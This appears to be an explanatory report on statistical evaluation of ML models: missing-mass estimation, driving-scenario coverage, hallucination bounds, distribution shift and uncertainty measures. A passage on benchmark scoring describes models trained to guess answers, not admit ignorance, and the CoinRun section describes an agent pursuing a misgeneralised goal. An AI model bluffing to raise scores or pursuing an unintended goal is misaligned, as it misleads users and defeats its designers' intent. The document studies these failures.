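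A heavier tail makes the estimate more precise. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) finds that if the number of kinds grows in proportion to n^α, the relative error of the Turing and Good estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2), which is about as fast as any method can achieve. A heavier tail means a larger α, and so more kinds that occur once. The developer can therefore know quite accurately how much is missing and still be unable to afford the data needed to reduce it.

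### When to stop recording traffic

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It requires that "the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios" meet the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence, as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). But according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) still had no reliable way to decide whether their test scenarios were comprehensive enough.

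One approach uses the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of picture cards. With 100 equally common cards, it takes 519 packets on average, and the last card alone takes 100. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting driving data:

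1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types, such as "lane change" or "emergency braking", and calculate how common each type is.
2. Add a hypothetical undiscovered type with a small probability p, and scale the other probabilities down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has turned up, repeat this many times, and find the number of draws that is enough in 95% of simulations.
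4. Stop if the recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared.

The table shows the number of scenarios required for two of their four data sets.

| Probability of the hypothetical type | Motorway, 45 known types | City, 30 known types | 3/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 46,007 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 47,876 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 299,600 | 300,000 |

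When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation gives almost the same answer as the rule of three, which is 3/p. The motorway figure in the last row is 11% too high, more than simulation error would explain. In the city data, some known types had probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000, so those types determined the answer in the first two rows.

The stopping rule has a serious gap because it considers each missing type separately. A thousand missing types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each would make up 1% of traffic, yet none would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000. The missing mass includes them all. The engineers also have to choose p, which Hauer and colleagues admit is difficult.

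Hauer and colleagues' data are too tidy to show how the rule would work in practice. They invented three of the four distributions, including both in the table. Even the rarest city types would occur about five times in 50,000 scenarios, so no type would occur just once and the estimated missing mass would be zero. The fourth distribution came from real American driving, but its six types were defined by hand, so no new ones could be discovered. They also warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

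### The heavy tail on the road

Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy* to show why the tail of rare events matters. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The first car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Its developers see each kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its developers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

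Counting the kinds of surprise that have occurred only once would distinguish the two cars long before they had driven the billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car would have had about 100 surprises. About 37 of the first car's surprises would be of kinds that had occurred only once, as would nearly all of the second's. The missing mass among surprises would therefore be about 37% for the first car and almost 100% for the second.

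Koopman's example shows what a heavy tail would do but doesn't establish that real traffic has one, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) also makes a conditional argument. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

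In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman is more confident that the problem will last. Many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car should stop and then drive on at the first, and stay stopped at the second. The world also keeps changing, so new kinds of rare cases keep appearing. Koopman thinks that making the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He points out that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help with cases the cars can't handle. This reliance supports his view that the tail is a practical problem, although it doesn't measure how heavy the tail is. Remote help also works only if the car recognises that it needs help.

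### Facts that occur once in a language model's training data

The same count can give a minimum rate at which some language models invent facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Facts of arithmetic are not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules.

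Their result concerns calibrated models. Suppose we group all possible statements by the probability that the model will generate them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. If 20% of the facts in new text are missing from the training data, then about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements it was never trained on. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, and far more are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

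With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of generated facts that are false is at least

K₁/n − Mis − 3q/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here K₁/n is the share of training facts that occur once, Mis is the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the maximum ratio of true statements to false ones. Suppose there are a million training facts, 20% of which occur once, and a million false statements for each true one. If Mis is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the last two terms total less than 0.7 percentage points, so at least 14.3% of the generated facts are false.

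The proof assumes that:

- the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world
- each document contains at most one fact, and all of these facts are true
- false statements greatly outnumber true ones
- every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, although a weaker version of the result relaxes this
- the model generates text without a prompt.

The first two assumptions are unrealistic but mostly favour the model, since errors in the training text would tend to add false statements. Calibration is the more important condition. A model that only repeats its training documents invents nothing, but its miscalibration equals the missing mass, which reduces the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore say that their result does not make invention inevitable. Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training on text,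 which can reduce invention but worsen calibration.

The result also gives no statistical reason for a model to invent facts of a kind that usually appears several times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, which are usually on many websites. Language models have nevertheless invented many references, so there must be another cause, such as having too few parameters to store all the titles.

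### Prompts and "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Its proof turns a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tests the classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. Apart from two correction terms that are often small, the model's rate of generating errors is at least twice the classifier's error rate. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also generate false ones. If 20% of birthdays in the training data occur once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to invent at least 20% of birthdays after only its initial training.

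Kalai and colleagues also explain why models keep making up answers after further training, and this explanation doesn't follow from the count of facts that occur once. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know".

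### Changing the share of single facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts were repeated. They first trained bigram models on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. These models generate each item based only on the one before. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. This is compatible with the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

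They then trained four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on fictional biographies. Again, the models invented less when fewer facts occurred only once. However, the number of training examples was fixed, so data with more repetition also contained fewer different facts. The experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer facts that occur only once from the effect of having fewer facts to learn.

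Miao and Kearns also made models deliberately less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. With 5% of the examples repeated ten times near the end of training, the smaller T5 model invented about 40% less. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while ordinary training would have continued to improve it slightly. In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased invention, and repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and invention, but they don't provide a reliable recipe for larger models. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for publication.)

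### Applying the bound to real models

Developers would find it hard to calculate the bound for a commercial language model, because they would have to recognise the same fact in many wordings. Kalai and Vempala accept that measuring calibration at the level of facts may be intractable. Copying also distorts the count. If fifty websites republish one false or obscure report, its claims look well established, but removing duplicate pages can make a widely reported fact look rare.

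The bound also weights facts by how often they occur in the training text. If users ask about obscure people much more often than the text mentions them, the model could invent answers more often than the bound suggests.

Making a model say less may not always help either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) uses a more abstract setting, in which an algorithm tries to generate valid strings from an unknown language. It proves that for any error rate above zero, there are collections of languages for which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, however narrow its output. Those collections are mathematical constructions, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary factual questions behave this way, and a model asked about a birthday can still reply "I don't know".

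## Testing on data unlike the training data

Estimates of what the training data lack are valid only if later inputs come from the same source as that data. To learn how a model performs on inputs from a different source, evaluators have to test it on some of those inputs. The result depends on how the two sources differ.

### Three kinds of shift

In an input shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Hospital C takes half its X-rays at the bedside instead of one in ten, which raises the pneumonia classifier's error rate from 3% to 7%.

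A shift in class frequencies is a change in the share of cases that belong to each class. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. If 34% of patients have pneumonia, about 90% of those it flags have the disease. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, only about 15% of those it flags do, even though the classifier is just as accurate on sick patients and on healthy ones as before.

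When the relation between inputs and answers shifts, the same evidence points to a different answer. If radiologists at hospital C use a stricter definition of pneumonia, an image that counts as pneumonia at hospital A may count as healthy at C. Sometimes only the relation between the answer and an incidental feature changes. In a face experiment from *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), a model trained on data in which gender and hair colour went together made the opposite predictions when the test data reversed the pairing. Under an input shift, in which a model trained only on people with black hair was tested on people with grey hair, the model merely became less confident.

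### Holding out whole groups

An ordinary test set comes from a random split, so it contains the same hospitals, scanners and months as the training set. To test for a shift, the evaluator splits the data by group:

1. Label every example with its group, such as its hospital, region, period or source.
2. Set aside one or more whole groups before doing anything else with the data.
3. Train on the other groups, keeping back a random part of them as an ordinary test set.
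4. Compare the model's scores on the two test sets.
5. If there are enough groups, repeat with each one held out in turn.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of this kind. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk.

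| Training data | Ordinary test set | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The pooled model's AUC of 0.931 was misleading, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana makes the loss look larger than it was. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of the NIH's, so about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network could easily do this, since one trained to recognise the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. When tested on each system separately, the pooled model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score in Indiana was no worse, although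 that score is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885).

Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its ordinary test set. When one system had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the model's score rose on the ordinary test set but not in Indiana.

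A model's scores can also fall within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for recognising COVID-19 on X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on a set of X-rays that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on another that ran until January 2022.

As with any test set, developers should not use the held-out group to choose between versions of a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for handling unfamiliar data is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose between versions. They tested nine methods on seven datasets, and careful ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that a model can have an unfair advantage if its developers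 start from a network trained on other images, because those images may resemble the held-out group.

Even a test set designed to match the original can be harder. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for the ImageNet collection of photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. WILDS, a set of benchmarks from 2021, tests models on data that differs from the training data in more obvious ways. Models identify animals in photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), classify satellite images from later years (FMoW), and look for tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital (Camelyon17).

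### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them on both. On many pairs of data sets, the models fell close to a single line,

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

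where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where differences in accuracy are otherwise hard to see. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, models with familiar accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% have unfamiliar accuracies of 78%, 87% and 97%.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% among 162 models on FMoW. On iWildCam, models first trained on ImageNet had a separate line, which explained 88% of the variation among them. The line for models trained from scratch explained only 54%.

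When Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, more data moved the models up the same line. If the line also holds at hospital C, more images from hospitals A and B could improve a classifier's accuracy there too. But two models with the same accuracy at A and B would have about the same accuracy at C, even if one had trained on ten times as many images.

The line is mainly useful for choosing between models. It cannot replace a test at hospital C, because the evaluator needs labelled images from C to estimate a and b.

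### Where the line breaks

In Camelyon17, a model's accuracy on the familiar hospitals barely predicted its accuracy on the new one. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is random guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model type's accuracy over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

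Improving a model's accuracy on familiar data can lower its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Teney, Oh and colleagues found this in Camelyon17 (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten versions of a network that differed only in their random starting values and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every version, further training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals but lowered it on the new one. A method that forced models to rely on different features made the trade-off much clearer.

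Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes and combined all ten versions, it disappeared. They also found the trade-off, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets. In such cases, a developer who stops training when accuracy on familiar data peaks will miss the model that is most accurate on unfamiliar data.

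Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label errors combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the line, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. To fit a wrong label exactly, a model has to use features unrelated to the answer. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar data but much more where those features take different values.

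### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

Some researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in one data source but not in others. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a test reveals that a model relies on such a correlation, and show that a benchmark meeting those conditions should not show accuracy on the line. Most popular benchmarks do show it, so success on them is poor evidence that a model avoids spurious correlations. In a later version of the abstract, they recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations.

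This is a strong objection to using such benchmarks as general tests of robustness, but it matters less to a developer who wants to sell to one hospital. If a marker on the X-rays predicts pneumonia equally well at hospitals A, B and C, a test at C should include that marker, although the result will not apply to a hospital whose X-rays lack the marker.

A benchmark can also show accuracy on the line overall when the correlation is negative on most of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images, the models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset with the lowest possible correlation and found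 one of 55,000 images (77%) on which it was −0.60.

These results are compatible because a large difference in accuracy on the other 23% can outweigh a small opposite difference on the rest. A model that is 20 points more accurate than another on that 23% and two points less accurate on the rest is still about three points more accurate overall.

A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so the researchers measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. It stayed negative even when those models had different designs from the ones used in the search. Random subsets showed the usual positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so difficult images alone do not explain the result. In the subset found by the search, 68% of patients were in one category of disease of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall.

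The size of the subset varied greatly between benchmarks. In the table, "reversed" means a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Held-out data | Largest reversed subset found | Share of held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about different groups of people | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital (Camelyon17, hospital 5) | 60,000 | 41% |
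| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 250 | 6% |

Choosing the held-out images least like the training images did not find these subsets. That method usually gave a positive correlation, so measuring how far inputs are from the training data can miss cases where better models do worse.

In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model in one setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support this as a possibility, since they show that better models tended to do worse on those images. But they don't show how much worse, and a correlation of −0.60 leaves many exceptions.

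### Estimating accuracy without labels

Hospital C may have thousands of X-rays but no radiologist with time to label them. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled data. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar test images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images, which is 97% for the pneumonia classifier. If the classifier's confidence exceeds that threshold on 94% of hospital C's images, ATC estimates its accuracy there as 94%, close to the true 93%.

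Other methods use different signals:

- Agreement measures how often several models give the same answer.
- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often the answer stays the same when the evaluator alters the image slightly.
- COTT compares the mix of predicted answers with the mix of correct answers in the familiar data, using a threshold to improve the estimate.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. For each data set, they ranked the models by predicted and by true accuracy and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. The table shows some of the results for the four methods that did best overall.

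| Data set and shift | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial blur, noise and similar changes | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
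| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, and much less well on many natural shifts. On the chest X-rays, a hospital that chose the model that COTT ranked highest would probably have got one of the worst models.

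Yu and colleagues think that overconfidence caused many of the failures. For example, models trained on photographs in which most blond people were women confidently classified blond men as not blond. When the researchers split another data set into groups without such a spurious correlation, the average results were much better, at 0.64 to 0.79. The background shifts in NICO++ probably caused little trouble because they mostly changed the inputs rather than how the inputs relate to the answers.

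Researchers still disagree about the best method. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, recommend the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident about individual images and spreads its answers across the classes. In *ODP-Bench*, however, the nuclear norm exceeded 0.7 on only seven of the 29 data sets, while ATC did so on 19 and agreement on 20. The two papers compared methods on different data sets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

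A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of accuracy. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of their own method, *ALSA*, which uses familiar data to learn the patterns of raw output scores that tend to accompany correct answers. On CIFAR-10.2, a recollected test set, one version of *ALSA* was off by 0.6 percentage points on average, another by 4.2 and ATC by 4.6. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, the two versions were off by 7.3 and 6.6 points, while a method related to COTT was off by 2.4. A hospital without labels could not measure these errors on its own data, so it would not know which method to trust.

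No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect every change in the relation between inputs and answers. If hospital C has exactly the same images as A and B but defines pneumonia differently, every such method will give the same estimate as before. A small labelled sample avoids this problem. If the true error rate is 7%, an estimate from 300 random labelled images from hospital C has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

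### Shortcuts

Models with similar scores on familiar data can perform very differently on unfamiliar data because they rely on different features. A model may rely on a shortcut, which is a spurious correlation such as a link between pneumonia and the marking that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the effect in a simple simulation. The right answer depends on an object's shape. The object's colour matches the answer with probability p in the training data but 1 − p in the unfamiliar test data. At p = 0.98, an ordinary classifier approached 99% accuracy on familiar data but scored only 14% on unfamiliar data. A classifier restricted to shape scored about 85% on both, so a test on familiar data alone would have made the ordinary classifier look better.

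Evaluators can sometimes expose a shortcut by removing the evidence that a model should need. If the pneumonia classifier still scored well with the lungs blacked out, it would have to be using something else. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score other models' answers, in this case to questions about images. The researchers removed the images and tested the models on the text alone. Text-only shortcuts worked well on data like the training data but poorly on unfamiliar data. A training method designed to discourage these shortcuts raised average accuracy across six unfamiliar tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

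Training a model on many kinds of spurious correlation can improve its accuracy on kinds left out of training, but can also make it less accurate on ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found both effects in two models that process text and images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on examples with a growing variety of spurious correlations.

### Underspecification

Shortcuts are one result of underspecification, a term that D'Amour and colleagues popularised in 2020. Training is underspecified if many models fit the data and score equally well on the ordinary test set. Details that seem irrelevant, such as the random starting values, then determine which of these models the developer gets. The ten networks that Teney and colleagues used had similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals but differed on the new one. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that copies of the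 language model BERT trained from different random values did about equally well on a familiar test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on a test designed to make shortcuts fail.

A larger ordinary test set cannot solve this problem, because it only measures accuracy on familiar data more precisely. Teney and colleagues say developers need to add information about the task, for example through extra labels or a design that favours reliable features. Training several copies of the model and comparing them on unfamiliar data will at least show whether it matters which copy is used.

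When training is underspecified, a model that works well on unfamiliar data may also have the highest score on familiar data, but the developer cannot identify it. Teney and colleagues found a different problem, inverse correlations, in which the model that works best on unfamiliar data has a lower score on familiar data, so a developer who chooses by that score will reject it.

### The CoinRun agent

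The same problem can affect the goal a program learns. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described experiments with CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward on this data. The levels had different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. A million more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two strategies, and either one could get a perfect score on a test set of such levels.

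When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its behaviour serves the wrong goal. A test that measured only how well the agent ran and jumped would not have revealed the fault.

Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Doing this in 1% of 100,000 levels produces about 1,000 levels that reward one strategy and not the other. Checking combinations of conditions could also have revealed the gap in advance, but only if someone had listed the coin's position as a condition.

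### What a passed test can support

Each held-out group tests one particular shift. If the pneumonia classifier meets its target at three new hospitals, the number in the FDA's draft example, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it misses the target is 63%, even assuming the three are a random sample. Meeting the target at all of ten hospitals would lower the limit to 26%, and lowering it to 5% would take 59 hospitals without a miss. Hospitals that share data with developers are unlikely to be a random sample.

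To extend a result to an untested hospital, the developer therefore has to argue that it resembles the tested ones. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that shows what such an argument requires. Let ε_S(h) be the error of a learned rule h on the familiar source and ε_T(h) its error on the target. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here H is the set of rules that the training procedure can choose from. D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. (D is half of what the researchers call the HΔH-divergence.) The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single rule in H can achieve.

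The proof uses the rule h* that achieves λ. h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most D. The two rules can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

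In CoinRun, each level can be treated as an example and each strategy as a rule. Going to the coin works everywhere, so λ is close to zero. Going to the end makes no errors in training, so ε_S is zero. But the two strategies always agree in training and nearly always disagree once the coin is elsewhere, so D is close to 1 and the bound allows complete failure.

If hospital C has the same mix of images as A and B but labels 20% of them differently, D is zero but λ is at least 20%, because any rule must get those images wrong in one place or the other. Unlabelled images can help an evaluator estimate D, but estimating λ requires labels from the target or a reason to believe that one rule works in both places.

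Reducing the apparent difference between two sources can therefore make a model perform worse. Some methods train a model to represent familiar and target inputs in the same way. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that these methods often match spurious features, such as backgrounds, and that some did worse than ordinary training. It also reports that its own method, which prepares the model for a range of possible targets, improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and by 6.6% on coloured digits.

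The bound is often too loose to use as a prediction. Suppose hospital C differs from A and B only in taking 50% of its images at the bedside instead of 10%. If H contains two rules that disagree on exactly the bedside images, D is 40 percentage points. With a familiar error of 3%, the bound is at least 43%, while the true error is 7%. Miller and colleagues also criticize such bounds for allowing a wide range of results when the results of real models often follow a precise line.

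A more specific argument can give a much better prediction. The classifier's error rate at hospitals A and B is 2% on images of standing patients and 12% on bedside images. Weighting these rates to match hospital C's even mix of the two gives 7%, which is correct. This works only if bedside images at C are as easy to classify as those at A and B. If C uses an older machine that raises the bedside error rate to 20%, the classifier's overall error rate there will be 11%.

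## Using the model's own uncertainty to find where data are thin

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels give one figure for a whole hospital. Developers can measure the pneumonia classifier's uncertainty on each image to find the ones for which it had too little training data. However, high uncertainty can also mean that the image is ambiguous, in which case more data won't help.

### Missing data and noise

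Suppose half of all patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia, and nothing else in the image shows which half. If the training data include four such patients, two of them with pneumonia, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 93%. With 400 such patients, 200 of them with pneumonia, it runs from 45% to 55%.

The extra patients remove most of the uncertainty about the rate, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. But a prediction for the next patient is still no better than a coin toss. Researchers call this remaining part aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more images of the same kind cannot reduce it. (A blood test might, because it would add information that the image lacks.)

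A single classifier's output mixes the two. A 50% probability of pneumonia could reflect 400 evenly split cases or almost no cases at all.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

One way to separate them is to train an ensemble, which is a group of models that differ only in their random starting values:

1. Train several copies of the classifier, for instance five, on the same data.
2. Average the probabilities they give for a new image.
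3. Calculate the entropy of the average, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of pneumonia. It is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of each copy's own probability, and subtract the average of these from the entropy in step 3.

The average in step 4 estimates the noise. The remainder measures how much the copies disagree, and it estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

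| Image | Probabilities from five copies | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pneumonia in an adult | 97%, 98%, 98%, 98%, 99% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Faint shadow, many training cases | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child at the bedside | 5%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Where data are sparse, the copies' answers depend more on their random starting values, so they disagree more than where data are plentiful. But the copies share a design and a training set, so they can share a mistake. If all five gave a healthy child a 98% probability of pneumonia, their disagreement would be zero even though they were all wrong.

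### Distance from the training data

A developer can also measure how far a new image is from the training images. Distances between raw pixels mean little, so most methods use features, which are the numbers in the network's last internal layer:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the centre μ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together.
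3. For a new image with features z, calculate the Mahalanobis distance to each centre, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), and keep the smallest.
4. Flag the image if this distance is greater than that of 95% of held-back familiar images.

The matrix puts the features on a common scale. A difference of 5 counts as half a unit if the feature has a standard deviation of 10, but as five units if the standard deviation is 1. (Surprise adequacy uses distances between activations in a similar way.)

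Another version uses the nearest training examples instead of the class centres. According to *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025), neighbours with conflicting labels indicate noise, while neighbours that are all far away indicate missing data.

Distance has the same weakness as activation ranges, because the network may never have learned the features that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aircraft, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is random guessing. The network had only needed features that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share many of those features with cats. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution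 Detection* (2025) also reports that distance methods work well on inputs very different from the training data but less well on similar ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the sets contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this recipe:

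1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that the model has not trained on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and let q be the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be at most q.

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 901st score. Suppose q is 0.70. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives 85% to "healthy", 10% to "bacterial" and 5% to "viral", the set contains only "healthy". If the probabilities are instead 45%, 40% and 15%, the set contains "healthy" and "bacterial".

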